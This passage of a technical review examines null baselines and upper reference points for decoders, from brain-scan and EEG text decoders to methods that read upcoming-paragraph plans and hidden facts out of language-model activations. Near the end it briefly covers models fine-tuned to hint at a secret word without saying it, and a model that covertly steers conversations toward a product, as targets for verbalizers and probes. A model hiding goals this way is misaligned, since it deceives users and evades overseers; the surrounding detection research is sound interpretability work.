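Their explanation uses conditional probabilities. Let W be the preceding text and M the continuation. Llama-2 alone predicts P(M | W) based on its own enormous training set. BrainLLM has also trained on the experiment's texts, so given a scan unrelated to M, it predicts roughly P(M | W) for those texts. The difference between these two predictions reflects style and doesn't depend on having the matching scan. Only the further improvement from shuffled to correctly paired scans depends on what the person was hearing or reading at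 that moment. Ye and colleagues saw a similar pattern with Tang and colleagues' method, so some of that method's gain over a text-only null may also come from style.

A shuffled null can still be too easy to beat if the wrong scan comes from a different story, because a decoder would only need to recognise which story the person was hearing. Swapping scans within a story would remove that advantage, as hard negatives do for a judge.

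### How large the gains are

The table compares decoders with their null baselines. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) also decoded magnetic recordings in *Beyond Parallel Tracking*, and the table shows their best version. The SBERT score is the cosine between sentence vectors.

| Decoder | Null | Measure | Null score | Decoder's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues' method, one whole story | Language model alone | BLEU-1 | 0.191 | 0.233–0.247 |
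| BrainLLM, the same story | Language model alone | BLEU-1 | 0.142 | 0.250–0.254 |
| BrainLLM, short continuations | Wrong scans | BLEU-1 | 0.167 | 0.190 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Chinese speech | Random scores | SBERT | 0.263–0.287 | 0.371–0.413 |
| Wang and colleagues | Random scores | BERTScore | 0.812 | 0.816 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Random scores | BLEU-1 | 0.108 | 0.156 |

The decoders in the first two rows have similar scores but very different nulls. Tang and colleagues trained their language model on Reddit stories, which resemble the test story, while BrainLLM used a version of GPT-2 trained on general text. BrainLLM's gain over its null is about twice as large, but this doesn't mean it got twice as much information from the scans, because its training also taught it the style of the stories, which GPT-2 alone had not learned.

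When given the wrong scans, BrainLLM kept 88% of its BLEU-1 score on the dataset in the table, and 92% and 95% on two others. Most of the score therefore came from the preceding text and the style of the dataset.

Wang and colleagues point out that their BERTScore of 0.816 is higher than the 0.810 that Tang and colleagues' fMRI decoder achieved. But Wang and colleagues' null baseline, which chooses words at random, also scores above 0.810, so by this comparison it outperforms Tang and colleagues' decoder too. Scores from different studies aren't comparable when the language models, texts and vocabularies differ.

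Decoders can also score below their nulls, which their scores alone don't show. When Zhang and colleagues ran a linear decoder like Tang and colleagues' on their own scans, it scored lower on BLEU than random choice for three of the six listeners they tabulated, including one for whom it scored 0.139 against 0.160. One of the weaker versions that Xiao and colleagues tested had a BERTScore of 51.46 out of 100, just below the null's 51.50, although its BLEU-1 was slightly above the null's.

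### Statistics for comparing a decoder with its null

A permutation p-value estimates how often a null run would do at least as well as the decoder. If k of N null runs score at or above the decoder's score, then:

p = (1 + k) / (1 + N)

If 3 of 200 null texts equal or beat the decoder, p is (3 + 1)/(200 + 1), or about 0.02. The added 1s count the decoder's own result as one more possible outcome of chance. If the decoder beats all 200 null texts, p is 1/201, or about 0.005. Without the added 1s, it would be zero, which no finite number of runs can justify.

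Guo and colleagues used this formula for the permutation tests in their 2026 study, while the Chinese fMRI study and Wang and colleagues used the plain fraction k/N. The choice makes little difference with hundreds of runs but matters with few. With this formula, ten null texts cannot give a p-value below 1/11, or about 0.09. They are enough to compute an average, but a test at the usual 0.05 threshold needs at least 19.

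A small p-value doesn't imply a large gain. In Wang and colleagues' study, every trial was significant at the 0.05 level, although the average BERTScore was only 0.004 above the null. When they tested 20-second windows separately, 20.8% were significant, compared with the 5% expected by chance. They quote 72% to 82% for Tang and colleagues' fMRI decoder, even though its BERTScore was lower.

These p-values also account only for the randomness in generating the null texts. Zhang and colleagues tested their decoder on a single article of 2,040 characters. Generating more null texts would make the p-value for that article more precise, but it couldn't show that the decoder works on other articles.

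Guo and colleagues (2025) used z-scores, which express the gain in standard deviations of the null scores, with the sign reversed for word error rate. This puts BLEU, word error rate and cosine similarity on one scale, but the z-score also depends on the length of the test text. Scores averaged over a text four times as long would vary about half as much between null runs, so the same gain that has a z-score of 3 on the shorter text would have a z-score of about 6 on the longer one. Comparing z-scores between studies is therefore risky unless their test texts are of similar length.

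Identification accuracy avoids judging the quality of the text. The experimenter compares the decoder's output with several candidate passages and checks where the true one ranks:

rank accuracy = 1 − (rank − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

If the true passage ranks third among 12, two of the 11 wrong passages outrank it, so rank accuracy is 1 − 2/11, or 0.82. Random guessing averages 0.5 regardless of the number of candidates. Guo and colleagues trained a decoder on scans of people listening to *The Little Prince* in Chinese. They then tested it on native French speakers who had heard 12 passages of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* in French or English. The decoder ranked the true passages higher than an untrained network of the same design did. This control uses the same real scans but removes everything the decoder learned from the training scans.

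A pairwise version of this test uses two outputs and two passages, and counts as a success if the correct pairing has a higher total similarity than the swapped one. Guessing succeeds half the time. Suppose the first output has a similarity of 0.50 with its own passage and 0.35 with the other, while the second has 0.40 with its own and 0.45 with the other. The correct pairing totals 0.90 and the swapped one 0.80, so the test counts as a success even though the second output is closer to the wrong passage.

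A decoder can identify text segments accurately and still fail to generate matching text. Wang and colleagues' decoder had a rank accuracy of 98.3% for ten-second segments with 359 candidates, which puts the true segment about seventh on average, but the text it generated scored barely above the null baseline. This is partly because identification combines ten seconds of signal, while text generation has to choose one word at a time. Speech rhythm may also have helped identification. The targets were word vectors placed along the recording's timeline, so a decoder that tracked only when words started and stopped could have identified some segments without recovering any meaning.

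Ye and colleagues measured how often BrainLLM gave the true continuation a higher probability with the right scan than with a wrong one. This win rate doesn't require the decoder to generate text. On the dataset with the most scans per person, it was 78.9%, compared with 50% by chance. When they withheld the preceding text, the generated text was worse but the win rate rose to 88.2%. The scan contributed more because the language model had less other information to use. For the same reason, the win rate was slightly higher for continuations that were harder for the language model to predict. A gain over a null therefore tends to be smaller on predictable text, even if the recording is equally informative.

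### Noise, EEG and teacher forcing

The most damaging use of a null baseline was in work on EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp. Several published models appeared to produce text from EEG recorded while people read. In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested one of these models with random numbers in place of the EEG.

The EEG recordings came from ZuCo, a pair of public datasets in which people read film reviews and Wikipedia sentences while an eye tracker recorded which word they were looking at. For each word, the model received 840 numbers describing brain rhythms in eight frequency bands, and a language model called BART turned them into text. Jo and colleagues also built versions with PEGASUS and T5 in place of BART. They trained each version once on EEG and once on noise, then tested both copies on EEG and on noise. No test sentence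 appeared in the training data.

They ran every test with and without teacher forcing. With teacher forcing, a model predicts each word from the true previous words instead of its own output. This is a standard way to train language models, but at test time it reveals most of the answer. To predict the fifth word of the bridge sentence, a model would receive "The bridge closed on", and "Monday" would be a reasonable guess without any EEG. If the model guessed "Friday", it would still receive "Monday" before predicting the sixth word, so its errors could not carry over into later predictions. The original study of the BART model had used teacher forcing in its tests.

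The table gives BLEU-1, in percent, for one of the two combinations of reading tasks they tested.

| Model | EEG in training and test | EEG in training, noise in test | Noise in training, EEG in test | Noise in training and test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 13.7 | 13.9 | 14.1 | 14.2 |
| PEGASUS | 8.5 | 8.6 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| T5 | 16.6 | 15.4 | 16.0 | 15.5 |
| BART, teacher forcing | 39.3 | 39.3 | 39.7 | 39.7 |
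| PEGASUS, teacher forcing | 38.2 | 38.3 | 39.1 | 39.2 |
| T5, teacher forcing | 43.5 | 43.5 | 43.5 | 43.6 |

Replacing EEG with noise made almost no difference to the scores. The BART and PEGASUS versions trained and tested on noise scored slightly higher than those trained and tested on EEG. Teacher forcing raised scores at least threefold, according to Jo and colleagues. Across all their tests, BLEU-1 rose by a factor of 2.6 to 4.6. The increase was much larger for longer runs of words. For example, BART's BLEU-4 on EEG rose from 0.3% to 7.3%.

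One test sentence was a review calling a film neither particularly good nor monstrous. With teacher forcing, the EEG and noise versions of BART produced the same garbled sentence, which had "good", "but", "is it" and "one" in the right places. Without teacher forcing, the EEG version wrote about a man elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946, and the noise version wrote about a man who had studied at the University of Virginia. Many outputs began with "He was", probably because the training data included many Wikipedia biographies.

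One possible exception is T5 trained on EEG, which lost about one BLEU-1 point in both combinations of tasks when the test input changed to noise. This could reflect a little real decoding, or it could mean that noise was unfamiliar to a model trained on EEG. Jo and colleagues give no error bars, so the difference could also be chance. Their results show that these models made little or no use of the EEG, but a better model or cleaner recordings might still reveal information about language in it.

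Teacher forcing also has milder forms. BrainLLM generates short continuations given the true preceding text, which may be only a few seconds of speech. Wang and colleagues gave their decoder the true start and end time of every word, which a user of such a device could not supply. Giving the null baseline the same help makes the comparison fair, but both scores are still higher than they would be in practice.

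### A reply to the noise result

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, repeated the noise test on ZuCo with eight models and found no statistically detectable difference between EEG and noise. They blame the dataset, because EEG changes with tiredness, attention and electrode position, and ZuCo has no repeated readings of the same sentence by the same person on different days. Such readings might help a model separate the effect of the sentence from everything else.

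The researchers collected a new dataset, COFETT, in which people read a sentence and then silently recalled it word by word. Each sentence came up 4 or 16 times over several days. The researchers also switched from scoring text to scoring vectors. Their models turned each EEG recording into a vector, and the score was that vector's correlation with the sentence's own vector. Across the eight models, the correlation ranged from 0.09 to 0.17 with EEG and from 0.01 to 0.07 with noise.

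This is some evidence that EEG can carry information about a recalled sentence, but it has several weaknesses. For all eight models, the noise scores reported for COFETT match those reported for ZuCo to two decimal places of a percent. Separate runs on two datasets with different sentences would almost never match this closely, so the noise scores probably come from ZuCo alone. If so, part of the gap between EEG and noise scores could reflect differences between the datasets.

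The new score also doesn't show that anyone can decode text from these recordings. When Zhang and colleagues went back to BLEU, ROUGE and word error rate without teacher forcing, EEG was less distinguishable from noise. Teacher forcing inflates the new score too. On ZuCo, supplying the true previous words raised BART's vector correlation from 0.06 to 0.64, whether the input was EEG or noise.

### Overlap between training and test items

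A decoder can beat every null described so far by reproducing text it memorised in training. If a test sentence, or one very like it, occurred in training, the decoder only has to recognise the recording and output the text that went with it. Noise and shuffled scans still lower the score, because the decoder needs the right recording to choose the right text. But the score is weak evidence of how the decoder would handle new text.

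COFETT probably has this problem. In the second half of the experiment, people completed 16 sessions of 252 sentences each, and every sentence appeared 16 times, which suggests that each session used the same 252 sentences. Zhang and colleagues put different sessions in the training and test sets to prevent leakage. If they separated the data only by session, every test sentence from this half would also have been in the training set. Recognising one of 252 known sentences could still be useful to someone who cannot speak, but it is much easier than open-ended decoding.

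Overlap between training and test data can be less obvious when the recordings come from continuous speech. Ye and colleagues split the story datasets into segments of about two seconds and assigned these at random to training, validation and test sets. No test segment was a training target, but its neighbours could be, and neighbouring segments share a topic and much of the slow fMRI signal. A test segment could also appear in training as the text preceding the next segment. Ye and colleagues checked this on one dataset by holding out whole stories, and reported similar results. In their 2026 study, Guo and colleagues held out whole stories from the start, which is safer.

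Test data can also influence a decoder through decisions about training. Wang and colleagues stopped training when the loss on the test set stopped falling, so they chose the final decoder partly for its performance on the test recordings. They did not choose their null this way. The effect may be small, but it could still matter when the gain is only 0.004. Zhang and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues avoided the problem by using a separate validation set.

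The language model may have been trained on the test text too. *The Little Prince*, *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and the Sherlock Holmes stories are widely available online. The null uses the same language model, so it also benefits, but perhaps less than the decoder does. If the model has partly memorized a passage, its proposals will include the true next words more often. A weak brain signal may then be enough to pick them out, while random choice would usually stray from the passage. Testing on unpublished stories would rule this out.

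An extra baseline can show how much a decoder depends on items it saw in training. For each test recording, the experimenter finds the most similar training recording and outputs its text. A decoder that does no better than this may only be retrieving training texts, even if it beats the noise and shuffled-scan baselines by a wide margin.

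## Lower and upper reference points in paragraph decoding

A null baseline sets the bottom of the scale for a decoder. An experimenter also needs the top, because a score of 0.55 is mediocre if a good decoder could reach 1 but impressive if nothing could beat 0.60. Pochinkov and colleagues measured both ends for their two paragraph decoders, along with several points in between.

### The experiment

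For the study, the researchers collected about ten million paragraphs written by the model under test, Llama 3.2 3B. They used another open model, Gemma 2 27B, to turn passages from educational web pages into a million writing prompts, each giving a type of document, a title, some topics and a rough length. Llama answered the prompts, and the researchers split its answers at every paragraph break. Anything between two breaks counted as a paragraph, including a heading.

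Llama generated its text at a temperature of 0.3. Temperature controls how random the sampling is. At 0.3, a token that would be twice as likely as another at a temperature of 1 becomes about ten times as likely, so repeated runs are more alike.

The empty-context method, or patching, copies the saved activations into a nearly empty prompt at every layer. The linear map in the autoencoder method reads only the updates that the last 12 of Llama's 28 layers added to the residual stream at the break. A more flexible map with a hidden layer did about as well.

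The researchers compared both decoders with four kinds of reference point:

- Blank context: Llama writes from the nearly empty prompt with nothing patched in.
- Revealed tokens: Llama gets the same prompt plus the first 1, 5 or 10 tokens of the real paragraph.
- Regeneration: Llama gets the full prefix and writes the paragraph again.
- Autoencoding: SONAR turns the real paragraph into a vector and back into text.

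### The normalised score

Raw scores are easier to interpret after placing them between the null and the ceiling:

normalised score = (score − null) / (ceiling − null)

The rescaling uses BERTScore's formula, with a measured ceiling in place of 1. With blank context as the null and regeneration as the ceiling, patching's average cosine of 0.43 becomes (0.43 − 0.20) / (0.82 − 0.20), or 0.37. The cosines in the table come from a Qwen3 embedding model.

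| Method | Cosine | Normalised | BLEURT | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank context | 0.20 | 0 | 0.192 | 0 |
| Patching | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.364 | 0.40 |
| Five revealed tokens | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.396 | 0.48 |
| Linear map | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.404 | 0.50 |
| Regeneration | 0.82 | 1 | 0.619 | 1 |
| Autoencoding | 0.94 | 1.19 | – | – |

The methods rank in the same order on both measures, but on BLEURT the linear map's lead over patching is half as large, and its lead over five revealed tokens nearly disappears, at 0.008. BLEURT scores had standard deviations of 0.14 for the linear map and 0.10 for five tokens. If the test used 1,000 independent paragraphs for each, the standard error of that 0.008 difference would be about 0.006, too large to tell the two apart reliably.

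A normalised score of 0.56 doesn't mean that the linear map recovered 56% of the plan, because getting the subject right may raise the cosine much more than getting the details right. The formula also works better on averages than on single paragraphs, because the ratio becomes huge or meaningless when a regeneration scores about the same as the blank-context text.

Autoencoding would be a poor ceiling because its input is the very text it has to reproduce. It measures the loss from passing text through SONAR, which is only 0.06 here. In *SONAR*, Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot (2023) give an example of a long sentence about a Canadian diabetes researcher that was decoded with every name intact and only small changes, such as "warned" for "cautioned". They note that SONAR's decoder may restore some information from its own knowledge of language, so a good reconstruction doesn't prove that the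 vector contained everything in the original.

A fairer ceiling for the linear map would be the score of a regeneration that is passed through SONAR and then compared with the reference. It would reflect both the loss in SONAR and the unpredictability of the paragraph.

### A second embedding model

Pochinkov and colleagues also scored the outputs with all-mpnet-base-v2, an older embedding model. Regeneration again scored 0.82, but patching fell to 0.33, five revealed tokens to 0.44 and the linear map to 0.51. The order didn't change, but the gap between patching and the linear map grew from 0.12 to 0.18.

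The normalised scores depend heavily on the blank-context score, which the appendix does not list for this embedding model. In *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations*, Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues (2024) used the same embedding model on text by Gemma 2 9B, and a blank context scored about 0.03. With that null, patching would have a normalised score of 0.38 and the linear map 0.61, close to the Qwen3 results. With a null of 0.20, as for Qwen3, the scores would be 0.21 and 0.50. The 2024 figure is only a rough guide because the model and the texts were different, so an experimenter should measure the null again for every scorer.

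### Subject and detail

The language-model judge gave a more mixed result than the embeddings. On its subject scale, a score of 2 requires only related fields, such as history and archaeology. On its detail scale, 1 means basic shared details and 2 means shared details with some supporting facts.

| Level reached | Blank context | Patching | Linear map | Revealed tokens | Regeneration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
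| Related subject or closer | 4% | 43% | 76% | 51% (ten tokens) | 99% |
| At least basic details | – | 52% | 57% | 55% (five tokens) | – |
| At least moderate details | – | 15% | 3% | 17% (five tokens) | 79% |

The linear map is better at finding the subject, with a normalised score of 0.76 to patching's 0.41. Patching is five times as successful on moderate details, but neither decoder does well on them. Even if the blank context scored zero, the normalised scores would be only 0.19 for patching and 0.04 for the linear map.

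Some of the five randomly chosen examples in the appendix show the same difference. Llama had written one paragraph about migraine triggers. The linear map produced a repetitive paragraph about managing migraines, while patching produced advice about sleep. Another reference paragraph concluded an essay on meritocracy, and patching matched its first five words, "In conclusion, the concept of", but continued with "nothingness" as the essay's subject.

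The linear map is therefore the better decoder for sorting upcoming paragraphs by subject. Patching would detect a particular claim more often, but neither decoder is reliable for that.

The judge's entity scale is less useful for this choice. The linear map did better on it, but the scale gives a point for naming an entity of the same type, so a confabulated entity can score higher than an omitted one. In the poetry conference example, "Cologne" could earn credit for being a city like Toronto, while patching's blank space for the location probably earned none.

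Headings may help explain why regeneration reached only 79% on moderate details. The judge gives −1 when neither text has any details to compare, and a heading may contain none. If those pairs stayed in the total, a perfect copy of such a heading would count as a failure. Reporting the −1 scores separately would show how much of the remaining 21% comes from variation between Llama's paragraphs.

### Why one regeneration isn't enough

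An average of 79% could mean that Llama has a 79% chance of repeating each paragraph's details, or that it always repeats them for 79% of paragraphs and never for the rest. Regenerating each paragraph once can't distinguish these cases, but regenerating it ten times can, and also shows whether a detail the decoder missed was predictable.

Regeneration is also not a strict upper limit on cosine similarity. Suppose every paragraph Llama could write from a given prefix has an embedding of length 1, and let m be the average of these embeddings, weighted by probability. The reference and a regeneration are independent samples, so their expected cosine is |m|². A text whose embedding points in the same direction as m would have an expected cosine of |m| with the reference. Since |m| is less than 1 whenever the embeddings differ, this typical text would score higher than a regeneration on average.

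If |m|² were 0.82 for every prefix, the typical text would score √0.82, or about 0.91. Using that as the ceiling would lower the linear map's normalised score from 0.56 to 0.50 and patching's from 0.37 to 0.33. There may be no real paragraph with exactly the right embedding, but an experimenter with ten regenerations can approximate it by choosing the one most similar to the other nine and scoring it against the reference.

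Several regenerations can also serve as extra references. The experimenter scores the decoded text against all of them and scores the regenerations against each other. The results then depend less on which paragraph Llama happened to write first. All the regenerations should use the same temperature as the original reference, because a higher temperature would make the paragraphs vary more and lower the ceiling.

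### What revealed tokens control for

Patching can help a model predict a paragraph even when there is no plan to transfer. It copies the activation at the last layer, which determines the probabilities for the next token, so the patched model can produce the paragraph's first word with little other information. If that word is "Migraine", the model can guess much of what follows. Revealing the first token to an unpatched model gives it the same help.

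The 2024 study by Pochinkov and colleagues shows how much the choice of reference point matters. Gemma 2 9B wrote about one topic and then another, and the researchers patched the activations from the break between them into a nearly empty prompt. The text generated after patching had an average cosine similarity of 0.79 with the original second paragraph. The average was 0.03 for a blank context, 0.38 with one revealed token and 0.70 with two. Patching beat the blank context by 0.76 but two revealed tokens by only 0.09. The researchers report a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for the smaller difference, but this treats 1,000 texts as independent when they came from only 20 pairs of topics, so the true uncertainty is larger.

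In the 2025 study, Pochinkov and colleagues tried to find which layers hold the information. They had a model write about cleaning a house and then about either kidney disease or monster trucks, and patched in some layers from one version and the rest from the other. Layers 0 to 25 of 42 had little effect on which topic the output resembled. The cosine changed by 0.15 to 0.25 in layers 25 to 35, then jumped by about 0.1 at the final layer. The researchers attribute that jump to the next token. This suggests that patching transfers more than the next word, though the test used only one pair of topics.

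Pochinkov and colleagues describe their decoders as comparable to a lookahead of five to ten tokens. This compares scores and doesn't show how far ahead the model plans. Five words can reveal the main event, as in the bridge story's opening, "The bridge closed on Monday", or leave the subject unknown, as in "In conclusion, the concept of". The linear map also scored higher than ten revealed tokens on subject and much lower than five on moderate details, so no single number of tokens describes its performance.

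If a revealed-token baseline's output includes the revealed words, the baseline gets credit for copying them, and an embedding model that gives extra weight to opening words will exaggerate that credit. Removing the same number of tokens from the start of every text, including the reference, solves this. The study also left out paragraphs when the revealed tokens would have made up more than half of the text. With ten revealed tokens, this excludes paragraphs shorter than 20 tokens, probably including many headings. A fair comparison would score every method on the same paragraphs.

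Llama's similarity to the reference levelled off at about 20 revealed tokens, with no substantial gain even at 100. Pochinkov and colleagues suggest two possible complications: the extra weight on opening words, and the tendency of a model without context to keep writing after a short paragraph should have ended.

### Outlines and earlier positions

The same researchers tested whether Llama's activations contained an outline of the whole document before it had written anything. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model summarised each finished text in a few bullet points, SONAR encoded the summary as a vector, and the researchers trained a new linear map to predict that vector from the activations just after the prompt. The judge found at least a moderate match on subject for 54% of the decoded outlines and at least minimal shared detail for 24%.

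This is weak evidence of planning, because the prompt had just given Llama the title and topics, and text inversion could recover them. Many errors were also strange. An outline about the extinct human species *Homo floresiensis* became one about dinosaurs, and one about student loans ended by repeating "Increased Expenditure". SONAR was designed for sentences, so it may handle lists badly. Encoding and decoding the true outlines would show how much of the failure comes from SONAR.

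The upper reference point for outlines was a second summary, which Gemma 3 27B wrote from the full text. It measures how closely two summarisers agree on the same document. A regeneration ceiling would instead require Llama to write the document again and the same summariser to outline the new version.

Pochinkov and colleagues patched each of the ten tokens before and after a paragraph break to find out when information about the next paragraph appears. They used Gemma 2 9B because Llama 3 combines a full stop and a paragraph break into one token. Across 20 pairs of topics, the average cosine similarity between the output and the second paragraph was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. They take this as moderate evidence that Gemma is "relatively myopic" and concentrates on the paragraph it is writing.

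Patching may be bad at finding plans mid-sentence, since a model that continues from a mid-sentence activation tends to finish the sentence. Another experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers replaced a token about five places before the real break with an artificial break, the cosine there was 0.45, so Gemma could produce content for the next paragraph as soon as it received a cue to start one. Gemma could have taken the topic from the prompt at that point, so the experiments show where patching can recover the next topic but don't settle when the model chose it. Small differences between the experiments are also unreliable, since the cosine at the natural break was 0.48 in one and 0.62 in the other.

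### Why the blank context is a weak null

A blank context removes the subject, the type of document and the style along with any plan for the next paragraph, so any decoder that conveys the title will easily beat this baseline. A stricter baseline would add the title to the nearly empty prompt. Another could patch in activations from a different paragraph break in the same document, which preserve the subject, but any plan they contain is for the wrong paragraph.

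The blank context is an especially poor null for the linear map, because the map doesn't generate text with Llama. A better null would give the map the average activation. The map would then predict roughly the average SONAR vector of its training paragraphs, which SONAR would decode into a generic passage in their style. If such passages had a cosine similarity of 0.35 with the references, the linear map's normalised score would fall from 0.56 to 0.43.

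Llama itself can reach 0.82 from the prefix alone when it regenerates the paragraph. The study didn't compare the decoders with a separate text-only baseline, although this is feasible. *Using Base LCM to Monitor LLMs*, an exploratory study, trained models to predict Llama 3.2 3B's paragraphs from earlier text alone. They reached an average cosine of 0.53, but this was measured in SONAR's own space and isn't comparable with the 0.55 above. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, tested text-only predictors on stories by four larger models, and activations reliably beat them only at predicting the type of the very next event.

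## Whether the activation supplied the matching content

A decoder can outperform blank-context, noise and shuffled-pairing baselines while producing only what a reader could have guessed from the prefix. Before crediting a match to the activation, an experimenter has to rule out both the prefix and knowledge from the decoder's own training as its source.

### The information limit

Call the prefix X, the activation A and the later text Y. The mutual information I(A; Y) measures how much knowing A reduces our uncertainty about Y. What X and A together tell us about Y splits in two ways:

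I(X, A; Y) = I(X; Y) + I(A; Y | X) = I(A; Y) + I(X; Y | A)

For a given model, X completely determines A. Once we know X, A adds nothing, so I(A; Y | X) = 0 and:

I(A; Y) = I(X; Y) − I(X; Y | A) ≤ I(X; Y)

The activation therefore can't hold more information about the coming text than the prefix does. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to information theory, gives the general theorem, the data processing inequality.

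The activation may also hold no less information than the prefix. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that for almost every setting of a transformer's weights, different prompts never produce exactly the same final activation at the last token. The paper also reports billions of tests on six models, none of which found two prompts with the same activation. If so, A identifies X, and the two sides of the inequality are equal. The activation then trivially "contains" the next paragraph's plan, because it contains everything that anyone could infer from the prefix.

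The proof concerns exact numbers, and nobody has an efficient way to recover a whole prompt from one final activation. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm needs the activation at every position. It tries tokens in the first position until the model reproduces the recorded activation, fixes that token, and moves to the next position. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) used a different search on GPT-2's last layer and recovered ten-token prompts exactly 66.9% to 97.5% of the time, depending on the number of candidate tokens considered.

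### What privileged information can mean

Li and colleagues call information privileged if it can be obtained by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. Under this definition, almost nothing about the later text is privileged, because anyone who can run the model can generate the rest of the paragraph. Plan decoding is better suited to a looser definition, in which information is privileged relative to a particular reader of the prefix if the target model (the one that produced the activation) has already computed it and that reader would miss it.

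This is consistent with the information limit because real readers have limited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted coded messages that contain the enemy's plans but are useless to someone who can't decrypt them. Decryption makes the information usable without adding any in the ordinary sense. Suppose the bridge story's prefix lists strain readings for twelve cables and gives the safety limit several paragraphs earlier. If the model has already compared the numbers, its activation may represent "unsafe" in a form a decoder can easily read, while a hurried reader of the same text would miss it.

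Whether information is privileged therefore depends on who is reading the text, and a decoder can look impressive simply because the text-only reader is weak. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to estimate the age of a blog's author, the period of a book, or the native language of an essay's writer. With almost all of the 32 phrasings they tried for each question, Qwen was more accurate when it read verbalizations of its own activations than when it read the text. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate than Qwen from the text alone.

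Training may also explain some of Qwen's improvement. The verbalizer was first trained to imitate descriptions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written after reading the text, but the copy of Qwen that read the text did not get this training.

Activations can also reveal facts about the model itself. The information limit assumes the reader knows the model, but a reader who has only the prefix doesn't know what the model learned in training. If a model has learned to steer every conversation towards one product, its activations could show this before the text does.

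### Answering from recovered text

Li and colleagues compared two verbalizers with a text-only reader on six kinds of factual question, such as which currency a country uses or which sport an athlete plays. The first, LIT (Latent Interpretation Tuning), is a trained verbalizer that reads the activations of every token at one layer. The second, Patchscopes, was applied to a single activation. The researchers inserted that activation at each of Llama 3's 32 layers in turn and counted Patchscopes as correct if any of the 32 outputs contained the answer. The text-only reader was an ordinary copy of the same model, which read the input and the question.

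They also built a pipeline that performs text inversion explicitly. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct text from activations, then gave the recovered text and the question to an ordinary Llama 3. The table shows average accuracy over the six kinds of question.

| Method | Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | All activations at one layer | 0.64 |
| Text-only baseline | Original text | 0.64 |
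| Inversion, then answer | Text recovered from all activations | 0.64 |
| Patchscopes, 32 attempts | One activation | 0.38 |
| Inversion, then answer | Text recovered from one activation | 0.31 |
| Patchscopes, one attempt | One activation | 0.10 |

LIT scored higher than the text-only baseline on athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76) and lower on the countries that foods come from (0.45 against 0.58). With Ministral, another model of similar size, the text-only baseline led 0.68 to 0.61. Patchscopes was also unstable. Running the same jobs in a different order raised its average on Llama 3 from 0.38 to 0.49, still well below the baseline.

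When the inverter had all the activations, it recovered the text nearly perfectly, with a BLEU score of 95 out of 100. With one activation the best score was 13, yet the pipeline still answered about three times as many questions as Patchscopes did in one attempt. In one example, "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005", much as the poetry conference moved from Toronto to Cologne. A decoded paragraph of the right kind with the wrong names could therefore come from an imprecise copy of the prefix as easily as from an imprecise plan.

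Inverting text would be enough to get LIT's score, so the score is not evidence that LIT does anything more. This does not prove that LIT actually inverts text.

Training can also encourage inversion, because quoting the recent text can help a natural language autoencoder's second model rebuild the activation. Bazzani and Mossing trained a version that received activations from 12 consecutive positions. On average, its descriptions contained a run of 11.2 tokens copied from the text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. They scored the rebuilt activations by the fraction of variance explained (FVE), where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average activation. Rebuilding from the descriptions gave an FVE of about 0.8, but a model that saw only the last 12 tokens of the text reached 0.64.

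### When the decoder and the target know different things

A verbalizer may answer a question about the target from its own knowledge. To find out how often this happens, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the target models, but not the verbalizers, on biographies of invented people. The input contained only a person's name, so the answer had to come from either the target's new knowledge or a guess.

In the first version, the facts suited the names. Mohammad Aziz, for example, came from Pakistan and liked cricket. LIT named the right country 72% of the time, and an ordinary model without the biographies scored 36% from the names alone. The second version shuffled the facts, so that Aziz came from France and liked skiing, and LIT's accuracy fell to 3%. When LIT read activations from a target that had learned the shuffled facts, its answers fitted the original facts better than the shuffled ones.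 The third version used made-up names and facts. Gravos Brixuna, for example, came from Veloria and played zephyrball. LIT and Patchscopes both scored 0.00 on every attribute, although the target had learned them.

They then reversed the roles, training the verbalizer but not the target on facts about invented people. A faithful verbalizer would have had nothing to report, but LIT averaged 27% accuracy and Patchscopes 37%. Lucky guesses probably explain some of the correct answers, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but none could have come from the target's knowledge. A plan decoder that made the same error would write a plausible next paragraph that the target never planned.

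Karvonen and colleagues replied with a more broadly trained verbalizer, which they call an activation oracle. On their own version of the shuffled test, accuracy rose from about 5% for untrained open models to about 14% with the full training, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The highest achievable score is unclear because the facts may not be firmly represented in the activations. The fine-tuned models answered over 80% of open-ended questions about the invented people but did little better than chance when the same questions required a yes or no. The baseline is also weak, because training might have made the oracle better at guessing common foods and sports. Giving the same oracle activations from the original model, which was not trained on the biographies, would have tested this.

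Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They made three copies of each of four models and trained each copy to hint at a different secret word (moon, ship or snow) without using it. The three copies of each model then processed the same text, which contained none of the words. A verbalizer trained only on the original model produced the copy's own word at 12% to 25% of positions, and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. Text inversion can't explain this difference, because it would recover the same text from all three copies.

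This shows that a verbalizer can read something the text doesn't contain, but a permanent secret is easier to find than a plan for one paragraph. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained models of the same kind, and simple linear probes identified the word each model was hiding almost perfectly, even in conversations unrelated to that word. They caution that the probes may have identified the individual fine-tuned model rather than the word.

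### How much work the decoder does

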